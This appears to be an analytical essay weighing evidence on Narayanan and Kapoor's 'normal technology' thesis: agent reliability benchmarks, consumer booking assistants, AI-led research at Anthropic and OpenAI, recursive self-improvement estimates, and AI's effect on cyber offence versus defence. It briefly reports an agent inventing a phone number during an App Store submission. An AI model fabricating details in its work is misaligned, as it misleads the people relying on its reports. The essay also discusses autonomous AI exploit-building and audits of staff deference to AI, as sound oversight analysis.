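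He didn't promise to give up the whole thesis. In the same conversation he predicted that AI's effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies", so even if an agent became reliable, he could still argue that people adopt things slowly. He also admitted that the speed limit isn't precise enough for a Metaculus question. He thinks people can still test it by collecting many indicators and judging which worldview they fit, which is reasonable but leaves open who would do the judging.

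### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the agent succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

| Chance of getting one step right | Success over 50 steps | Success over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 97% |

An agent can therefore look almost perfect at any given moment and still be unreliable at booking flights. Raising the success rate on the shorter task from 61% to 95% means removing nine out of ten errors, and according to the speed limit thesis, developers find the remaining errors mostly by deploying the agent in the real world.

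But an error ruins the task only if nobody fixes it. If the agent noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its 99% reliability would in effect be 99.9%, and developers wouldn't have had to find those mistakes for it. Cotra made roughly this argument. She suspects that AI systems are unreliable because one or two of their abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from few examples, are still below human level, and that once those abilities catch up, the problem could go away without massive data collection. Narayanan replied that he thinks a long delay is most likely but "not logically required".

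After a sudden success, a defender could use that concession to argue that the thesis never strictly ruled it out. But Narayanan had largely undercut that defense a few moments earlier by saying that such a success would change his mind.

### Computer use in 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a set of 108 tasks for AI agents to do on a desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's rules, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, react to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence.

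The benchmark has two scores, which give very different impressions. Full completion counts a task only if everything is right at the end. The partial score gives credit for intermediate results, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The table also includes a later result from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a family of computer-use models.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
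|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | not given |

Full completion is the relevant score for Narayanan's conditions, because an expense claim that is 55% right is still wrong. The partial scores show that the agents complete about half the work, but they then drop a constraint, miss a new message, guess when they should have asked, or fail to check the result.

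Using more computation didn't solve this. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5, but it fully completed about 21% of tasks, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5, and its partial score was only about five points higher. Narayanan had told Cotra that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation alone could make agents reliable, and on this evidence he was right.

The pattern of failures is more favourable to Cotra. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take over 163 minutes. Success falls with task length, as it would if errors compounded, but more gently than the simple formula implies. If its errors were independent, an agent that completed 24% of half-hour tasks would complete about 6% of hour-long tasks and almost no two-hour ones. Yet Opus 4.7 completed 18% of all the tasks,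 most of which take more than an hour. So the agents seem to fail more from getting stuck on particular obstacles than from steadily accumulating small errors. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them, one of the abilities Cotra thought was missing.

Booking a flight is a much shorter job than most of these. On OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older benchmark whose median task takes a person about two minutes, Opus 4.8 scores 83.5%, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several models have reported scores above the human level. A booking falls somewhere between the two benchmarks, since it is short but involves money, personal details and a website that may change. Even at an 83.5% success rate, an assistant would fail on about one booking in six.

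These results date from June and August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what agents can do now. Later scores may also come from different tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, reports results on an 82-task subset of OSWorld 2.0.

### The Princeton group's measurements

Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to measure reliability themselves. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), they and their colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months. They gave each model the same tasks five times, reworded the instructions and made the tools fail at random. Some of the tasks came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings.

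The models became much more accurate over the two years but only slightly more reliable. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, although the newest models broke fewer rules overall.

Rabanser and colleagues define reliability slightly differently from how a traveller would. They compute consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that fails all five also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. A model that improves from never managing a booking to managing it four times in five therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, though a traveller would prefer the improved version.

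The group had a good reason for this, since it wanted to separate how often agents fail from how they fail. But it means a small gain in the reliability score doesn't show that agents have become only slightly more useful. The group also has a stake in the result, because its members expected slow gains in reliability. They say they chose their metrics before running the experiments so that this expectation wouldn't influence the choice.

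The original consistency formula contained an error that favoured their view. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it gave a score of zero to every task on which the five attempts didn't all have the same result. The preprint's consistency scores ranged from about 0.30 to 0.75, and those in the corrected table range from 0.55 to 0.87, though newer models and other corrections account for some of the change. The group published the correction and credited the outsiders who spotted the error. It still finds that reliability lags, and that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on general assistant tasks.

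How large the lag looks depends on the scale. Between the least and the most reliable agent in the tracker, the reliability score rises from 0.69 to 0.87, which looks modest next to a rise in accuracy from 17% to 75%. The gap is much smaller in proportional terms, since the shortfall from a perfect reliability score falls by 58% and the failure rate falls by 70%. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also think proportionally in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, where they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

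The post also discusses how they could be wrong. They calculate that reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they don't believe it will. They also say that reliability would stop being an issue if agents reached 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track for that. That threshold is for agents working alone where the stakes are high. In April 2025 Narayanan asked only for an agent good enough for shopping, or one that people would want to use. Anyone who now required 99.9% accuracy from a shopping assistant before counting it as evidence against him would be moving the target.

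#### An app for a thousand dollars

The group came closest to the slow, expensive agent in an experiment with Apple's App Store. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it published, which meant signing the app, filling in Apple's forms and taking it through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where some login details were. The attempt cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether the review had finished. The agent also invented a phone number for the review process.

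This is more impressive than buying a lamp online, and a small team did it at a price no customer would pay for a simple app. It still falls short of what Narayanan called super convincing, because he asked for reliability and the experiment was a single run. With 95% confidence, one success rules out only success rates below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that an agent works at least 99% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that a best-case demonstration doesn't establish practical reliability.

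### Consumer assistants

When Narayanan set his conditions, the available products were far from meeting them. A few months later, in July 2025, Lee tested OpenAI's latest agent on grocery shopping (*ChatGPT Agent*, 2025). It read 15 of the 16 items on his list correctly, but got stuck at the supermarket's login page and gave up. Lee thought it was a big improvement on its predecessor but not nearly reliable enough to trust.

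In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a free phone app that carries out errands with its own web browser. OpenAI followed with dots, which costs $100 a month. Both come much closer to the assistant Cotra described, because they work without technical setup and handle many kinds of errand. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* reports that Muse planned a family trip to Switzerland and offered to book it, and that dots guided a reviewer through cancelling her subscriptions. The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks* reports that, in a two-week test, both assistants repeatedly failed to get a table at a sought-after restaurant before dots succeeded.

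Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* tested AI agents on flights in November 2026. Google's Gemini agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare from Washington to Cancún, then stopped once to ask for passenger details and again to ask for permission to buy. Muse took three minutes to find a fare that was $138 cheaper. United Airlines had just announced that it would block AI agents from booking.

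Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa’s job easier?* describes giving Muse $200 and two weeks to buy presents for five invented relatives. Some retailers' bot defences blocked purchases, but Muse bought several items, and some of them arrived on time. Rzeczpospolita's *Cztery kursy Ubera i znikomy ruch na Airbnb* reports that Visa had 22 shopping agents buy a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device in a simulation, and they did it correctly 57% of the time.

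Few people are buying things this way. Reuters reports that Muse has been downloaded more than 10 million times, but the Polish newspaper reports that agents ordered only four Uber rides in the busy week of Halloween. Outside agents had placed a few hundred orders in total at the delivery company DoorDash, whose app handles nearly a billion orders a quarter.

Low use of agents is ambiguous evidence about their reliability. Ordering an Uber takes about 50 seconds, so there is little to delegate, and two thirds of the people Expedia surveyed said they wouldn't trust a bot with a purchase or booking. If an airline blocks an agent, nobody learns whether the agent could have booked the seat. These obstacles support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow adoption, but they can't also show that agents are unreliable.

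### Whether the conditions have been met

As of late November 2026, personal assistants haven't met the condition, though they have come closer than the benchmark scores suggest. The products exist, they are fairly general, and people want to try them. Muse and Gemini stop for approval before paying, which seems wise given the failures in the reported tests. A critic could argue that the condition has been met, because an assistant that needs supervision may still be one "you'd want to use". The condition's wording doesn't settle the matter. Narayanan also said he would want to understand what had happened if the barriers fell within a year or two "even for one application", which is a lower bar than a general assistant.

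The slow, expensive agent hasn't appeared either, and this condition is easier to make precise. Organisers could give an agent 300 real travel requests on websites that allow agents, and let it pay for refundable fares without asking anyone. Booking the wrong city, date or passenger would count as a failure, as would falsely reporting that a booking had succeeded. If the agent made none of these mistakes, its failure rate would almost certainly be below 1%, however long it took.

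Transfer from games and simulations is the hardest to score. Cotra thinks AI companies hope that, for example, 10 million rounds of practice on video games will cut the real-world examples an AI lawyer needs from 10 million to 10,000. She worries that they could succeed, because she thinks slower, data-heavy development would be much safer. Outsiders would have to know what a system had trained on to check for such transfer, and she noted that they don't. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence of it, because it shows learning within games and not transfer out of them. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT Agent on hard tasks created for the purpose, and the agent got better at real grocery shopping, which is weak evidence of transfer. Narayanan said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill, such as wedding planning, mostly in a laboratory.

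AI's failure so far to book flights reliably does little to vindicate him, because his opponents expected it too. In their joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps said they wouldn't be that surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably handle "book me a flight to Paris" at the end of 2029. They meant as reliably as a human travel agent, who may pick an inconvenient departure but won't book London by mistake and then claim to have booked Paris.

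Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a reliable assistant by the end of 2026 is 0.2 on the fast view and 0.05 on the normal view. For a reader who starts at 50% on the fast view, the assistant's arrival would raise that to 80%, while its absence would lower it only to 46%. Narayanan thus accepted a test that could weaken his view more than it could support it.

The joint statement extended the prediction beyond 2026 without loosening what he had said in April. The *AI 2027* authors think the flaws will plausibly be gone within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will likely take much longer. An agent that matched a travel agent in 2028 would therefore count against Narayanan and Kapoor, even though the original two-year window had closed. If agents still booked the wrong city in 2036, that would count against the *AI 2027* authors.

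## Handing over research and decisions inside AI companies

Cotra would not have been very reassured if AI assistants kept failing to book flights. She told Narayanan that AI companies might not bother to build a great assistant yet, because it is hard to do now and would be much easier once AI had sped up their own research. In that scenario, the companies would meanwhile earn enough to keep going and use AI mainly to develop better AI and better chips. People outside the companies would notice little for a few years, then see many changes at once.

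Cotra asked Narayanan to suppose that outsiders could see the companies' logs, surveys and internal trials of how much AI raises productivity for research engineers, sales staff and everyone else. She asked him to suppose also that these showed staff rapidly deferring to AI systems "in really broad domains", with the systems reaching the level of a team lead, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

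A company could meet some parts of this condition without the others. Deference means acting on an AI system's judgement, not just using its work. This deference has to spread quickly, and beyond the technical tasks that AI companies are best at automating. The AI has to direct work as well as do it, choose suppliers, and spend money. Outsiders also have to be able to see all this, and Cotra thought they probably wouldn't be able to.

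Narayanan could accept this evidence and still discount exam results without contradicting himself, because a firm that lets an AI system run its purchasing has changed how it works.

Narayanan's answer to Cotra is harder to reconcile with his earlier prediction that outside effects will be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". Taken literally, that prediction means nothing in the crystal ball should change his mind. A more charitable reading is that he was expressing confidence, and later explained its limits in his answer. But if companies had handed over their decisions to AI, a defender of the thesis who still relied on the earlier remark would be contradicting what Narayanan told Cotra.

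How much such evidence should change anyone else's view depends on which effects they care about. AI companies are the easiest place for AI to spread, so deference to AI there would be weak evidence about hospitals or courts. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that the most important ones are the AI companies, the government and the military. Cotra similarly said that Narayanan was asking when AI would take the last job, while she was asking where it would first have explosive consequences.

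### Why self-improvement is not a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor

The most consequential thing an AI company could hand over is AI research itself. In their April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that this might bring "unbounded speedups in methods", but they thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to reach "a singular, discontinuous moment" of self-improvement. The AI Futures Project replied that its own model contains no discontinuities either; exponential growth is continuous but can still be dangerously fast.

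That reply exposes a weakness in the prediction, because the essay doesn't specify how fast an increase can be and still count as gradual. If the automated share of research doubled every two months, the increase would be gradual in the sense that there was no sudden jump, but it wouldn't feel gradual to anyone working at the company.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying AI would remain. Self-improvement is therefore not a crux for them, although they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

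These statements are consistent, because an event can make you less confident in a thesis without making you reject it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Narayanan and Kapoor are 95% confident that AI's effects will be slow if self-improvement doesn't happen and 70% confident if it does, and that they give self-improvement a 10% chance. Their overall confidence is then 92.5%. If self-improvement arrived, their estimate of the chance that they were wrong would rise from 7.5% to 30%, but they would still think they were probably right.

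However, the concession weakens the reason they give. If outside bottlenecks made self-improvement irrelevant, achieving it would change nothing, so they must be somewhat unsure about the bottlenecks. They would have reason to be unsure, because AI systems that kept improving faster and faster without more staff, chips or data would show that the bottlenecks to building AI were weaker than they thought, leaving only the bottlenecks to deployment to slow things down.

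The footnote also doesn't specify what would count as achieving recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several uses of the term. In the loosest sense, a technology contributes to its own improvement, as AI already does and most technologies have. In another sense, research becomes automatable, meaning that AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, even if companies still employ the humans. A stricter sense is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow ever faster with no increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The strictest is an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

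A self-sustaining acceleration fits the footnote best, because it would show that the bottlenecks to building AI don't limit progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor haven't chosen a definition, so a defender of the thesis could pick a stricter one after the event.

### What the companies report

In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its development work its Claude models do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different shares in their headlines, but both are large majorities.

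AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, but people still review it, so the company is not simply deferring to AI. According to The Next Web, human review has become the company's bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that when you speed up one part of a process, the remaining parts limit the gain. If writing code takes half of an engineer's week and AI makes it instant, the engineer becomes at most twice as fast.

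This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, since a human bottleneck appeared even at one of the companies keenest to use AI. But Anthropic could remove it by letting Claude approve the code it writes. If the company did that widely, it would meet part of Cotra's condition.

Research decisions are closer to what she had in mind. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models.

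In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This is the closest thing to an AI team lead that has been publicly reported. However, Claude did this work under human supervision, and the figures come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI made a more modest claim the same month, in *Research acceleration*. It announced an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

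OpenAI had also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth doesn't establish a wholesale handover, because the company didn't give the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI makes staff far more productive while humans still set the direction, or AI fully improves itself. Anthropic places itself on the second path and doesn't claim to have handed over the direction of its research.

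### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate anyway, using the few figures that are public.

Their model follows a loop. Researchers find better algorithms, which produce a more capable AI system from the same amount of computing power. The more capable system adds to the research effort, which finds still better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration only if each turn adds proportionally more than the last, and this depends on three quantities:

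- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The capability gained from better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for an AI system's overall capability, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The research effort gained from each extra point of capability is the quantity that nobody has measured well.

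The product of the three has to exceed 1. If the return is 1, growth slows down unless a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency brings at least a 2.7-fold gain in research effort. The efficiency gain also brings 6.5 points of capability, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

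It probably didn't. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

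The gap between 9% and 15% is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each gives a different threshold in their formula.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (initial training only) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of development) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of development) | 7% |

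The loop would already be strong enough under the highest estimate and the fourfold productivity claim. But technical workers METR surveyed reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That works out to 2% to 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. The thresholds would be higher if research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's coding figures suggest it might have.

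Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the September guide that the AI community is "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. On the main estimate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs if the fourfold claim is right, and a little over a quarter if the gain is twofold. "Nowhere close" is defensible on the lower figure but looks too strong on the higher one, and the trend is making it harder to defend.

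Even if the loop did become strong enough, the acceleration might be confined to what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and improving algorithms, where a computer can easily check the answer. The economy depends on broader capabilities, which might improve much more slowly if they need data that is hard to get. AI would then be improving itself while its economic effects remained gradual, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right that self-improvement wasn't the crux. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though they warn that a narrow system might discover methods that lead to broader progress.

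The acceleration could also stop early. If training an AI system takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls only to about half, because the other process hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which would look like self-improvement while it lasted.

Outsiders might not notice the start of recursive self-improvement either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the ratio of the strength of the feedback to how quickly further progress gets harder. When this ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next round of development. But the ratio can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it stays below 1. The pace of progress in a given year would therefore not show whether the condition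 in Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote had been met.

### Two research questions and six days

Narayanan and Kapoor conceived the project that became *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), and both co-authored the study. The team wanted to know whether a researcher could hand an entire project to an agent, which is the mechanism behind many forecasts of self-improvement, including *AI 2027*.

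The researchers took one central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to design an alarm that goes off when new data have made a certain kind of prediction model less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. It had to write a paper, which the original paper's authors then graded as a conference reviewer would.

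The personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents lacked judgement. The agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ideas for an alarm, gave up on each after weak experiments, and argued that no alarm of the kind it had been asked for could beat existing methods. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again.

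This is some evidence against the idea that AI can already do a research leader's job, but the study is small and its reviewers weren't independent. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and co-authored the study. The core team also disclosed that some of its members think imminent self-improvement leading to runaway superintelligence is unlikely, and that this view could have affected the study's design and interpretation. Readers can check some of the work because the team published the full reviews, which contain specific complaints about hand-picked data and unsupported conclusions.

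Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw mostly the same failures. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. Staff at AI companies may therefore be using systems that do better. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra.

The weakness might not last long. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and Kirgis and colleagues note that training agents against the verdicts of a reliable automatic judge of research could drive quick progress. They can't tell whether they have found such a judge, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

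They also acknowledge that AI companies may not need this kind of research to speed up. Agents already beat experts at some tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster, and much of the companies' progress might come from tasks like that. The study is therefore better evidence about whether AI can lead research than about whether it can accelerate it. Before the experiment, the team asked 12 collaborators how likely a paper was to earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. But Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how much an accepted paper would have changed their view on self-improvement, and that prediction would have been more useful here.

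The disclosure of bias is weak evidence of a moving target, because it describes what some members of a large team are known to think, and the September 2025 guide had already separated self-improvement from superintelligence. A suspicious reader could still see a retreat, since the disclosure is milder than the "nowhere close" of September 2025 and describes only imminent and runaway self-improvement as unlikely.

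### How much of Cotra's condition has come true

| Part of the condition | Nearest public evidence in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid handover | Claude-led share of Anthropic's research up from under 1% to 26% in six months | Met for research, if the ratings are sound |
| Team-lead level | Claude "leads" under supervision; agents ran two outside projects badly | Partly met at most |
| Broad domains | Company figures on code and research | Not shown |
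| Procurement | None in those figures | Unknown |
| Significant money | Agents with $3,000 budgets in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Unknown inside companies |

The ratings behind the first row deserve some caution. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents reviewed more leniently than human experts, mostly giving weak rejections where the experts gave firm ones. Judging who led a piece of work is different from judging its quality, so Anthropic's models may be better at it, but outsiders can't check.

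The small budgets in the last row don't inspire much confidence either. Both Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent while their papers were still failing their own reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol spent nearly all of its budget in two days, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own statements to judge most of the condition. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need, including how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how research spending is split between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research. The companies also have reasons to publish impressive numbers. Investors like such numbers, and Anthropic used its figures to argue for a global mechanism that could slow or pause AI development.

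It would be unfair to blame Narayanan for this. He told Cotra that he strongly supported giving outsiders such a view, because it would help keep change continuous. But without that view, his condition could be met and no outsider would know, so the thesis would appear to have survived.

Even with full access, auditors would need a way to measure how much staff defer to an AI system. Counting how often staff follow its recommendations wouldn't be enough, because they might be checking each one and finding it sound. Auditors could instead plant bad recommendations, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, and block any that staff accepted before they did harm. Some would appear to come from the AI system and others from a human team lead. If staff in research, sales and purchasing caught the errors attributed to the AI no more often than those attributed to the team lead,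 they would be giving the AI a team lead's authority, and Narayanan would have the evidence he said would change his views.

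## Evidence that AI favours attackers over defenders

Narayanan gave Cotra two more conditions, both about safety. They test the half of the thesis that says people can control AI without solving alignment, because defences can grow along with the threat. Slow adoption does little to protect that half, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026).

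Narayanan gave the first condition when Cotra asked whether AI could reach a level of capability at which humanity should stop, at least until it had built protections that might take years. He said the answer depended on information nobody had yet. He would be convinced that such a level exists if the balance in computer security shifted towards attackers as capabilities increased, and then "maybe we should consider where to apply the brakes". In April 2025 he saw no evidence of such a shift in any domain and thought cybersecurity was in a pretty good place.

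The second condition concerns pandemics, where Narayanan thought the world was in a terrible position even without AI. Cotra asked him to imagine a randomised trial showing that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He first answered, with low confidence, that governments should tighten other bottlenecks, such as the screening of orders for materials. When Cotra asked what should happen to AI development in the meantime, he accepted that "some version of a pause" could be warranted. The trial would have to be compelling enough, and pausing would have to keep the capability from attackers, which it wouldn't if freely downloadable models were already about as good as the best ones.

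Cotra also got him to agree that he was assuming both that defence will come out ahead if people build it up step by step and that there will be a clear warning if it doesn't. He said that if the warning never came, it would most likely be because nobody had done enough of the right measurement. That is fair, but it means that a lack of alarming data supports his view only if somebody has been collecting the data.

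### Why a stronger attacker is not enough

A model that gets better at breaking into computers doesn't by itself meet the first condition, because defenders can use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. In April 2025, the Knight Institute essay called for measuring the balance between offence and defence in each domain, rather than offence alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software odd inputs to see what breaks. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. But a fuzzer only finds flaws, and a person still has to turn them into an attack. AI agents can now do both, so the precedent covers less of the problem than it seems to.

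Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it, and AI may not speed up finding and fixing equally. The figures below are invented and cover one flaw from the day a company releases its software.

| | Attackers find it | Defenders find it | Repair takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | day 200 | day 150 | 40 days | Repaired on day 190, in time |
| Both sides search ten times faster | day 20 | day 15 | 40 days | Repaired on day 55, exposed for 35 days |
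| Repair is also ten times faster | day 20 | day 15 | 4 days | Repaired on day 19, in time |

In the middle row, both sides have the same AI and the defenders still find the flaw first, but the attackers get in anyway. Equal access to AI is therefore not enough to preserve the previous balance between attackers and defenders.

This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their economic argument implies that work such as repair will stay slow. A hospital has to test an update, schedule the downtime and perhaps wait for a supplier, and a better model doesn't remove those steps. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, attackers should gain a temporary advantage whenever AI makes flaws easier to find. The two halves of the thesis can both be true only if defenders fix security flaws faster than organisations make other changes, or if other layers of defence hold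 until the flaws are fixed.

Narayanan told Cotra that the usual argument for attackers, that they need only one way in among a million, ignores defence in depth, the use of several independent barriers that an attacker must get through in turn. A useful measure of the balance would therefore test complete attacks on whole systems. It would set automated attackers against automated defenders on the same systems, count repair time, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. The trend would matter more than any single score, because his condition is about a balance that shifts as capabilities increase.

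### What DARPA measured

His model for such a test was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the American defence department's research agency. Automated systems had to protect software from one another without human help. Defences had to work within seconds, and each system had to do the whole job of keeping its software secure, whereas most evaluations test one skill at a time. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan regretted that, as far as he knew, the contest ended in 2016 and nobody repeated it.

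DARPA already had a successor under way when he said this. Its AI Cyber Challenge began in 2023 and held its final in August 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, or about 61% of the planted flaws. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

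The result is encouraging for defenders, and it covers repairs, which most security benchmarks leave out. But the competitors no longer attacked each other, so Narayanan was right on the point that mattered most to him. A contest without attackers can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, or how long a hospital would take to install a repair that an AI system had written in minutes.

### The record of 2026

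Most of the prominent results of 2026 measure only one side. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Mundakkal (2026), in *Mythos, Measured*, a report for the technology-services company Hexaware, writes that the institute confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete a 32-step simulated attack. This is an advance in offence. To measure the balance between attack and defence, the institute would have to let a defender with the same model protect the same network and see how often the attack still succeeded.

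OpenAI's "Critical" level also measures offence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that a model reaches this level when it can, with no human involved, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level. The definition doesn't cover how well defenders do with the same model, so a model could reach "Critical" whether the balance moved towards attackers or defenders.

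The evidence of repair is just as one-sided. Mundakkal attributes 271 fixes in one version of the Firefox browser to a single evaluation with Mythos. In *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, Gwern summarises the account of that work as saying that more security bugs were fixed in April than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can no longer use these flaws on computers with the update installed. But unlike Firefox, most software is not well known and has no security staff of its own.

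Elsewhere, repair has lagged. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. One security expert told the magazine that flaws are easier to find than to fix, and that his field already had a backlog of known flaws it never got round to fixing. He concluded that Mythos changed little. One could equally conclude that a tool that mainly adds to the backlog mainly helps attackers. However, the 99% figure dates from the announcement, before most software makers could have done much to fix the flaws, so it is only a baseline and can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

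The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported developments on both sides in a single week. Google said with high confidence that criminals or other hostile actors had used an AI model to discover and exploit an unknown flaw, which the newsletter calls the first documented case of its kind. Microsoft's AI scanner found 16 new flaws in Windows, four of them critical. These counts don't establish that defenders gained more, because nobody knows how many of the 16 an attacker would otherwise have found, or how many AI-assisted attacks went undetected.

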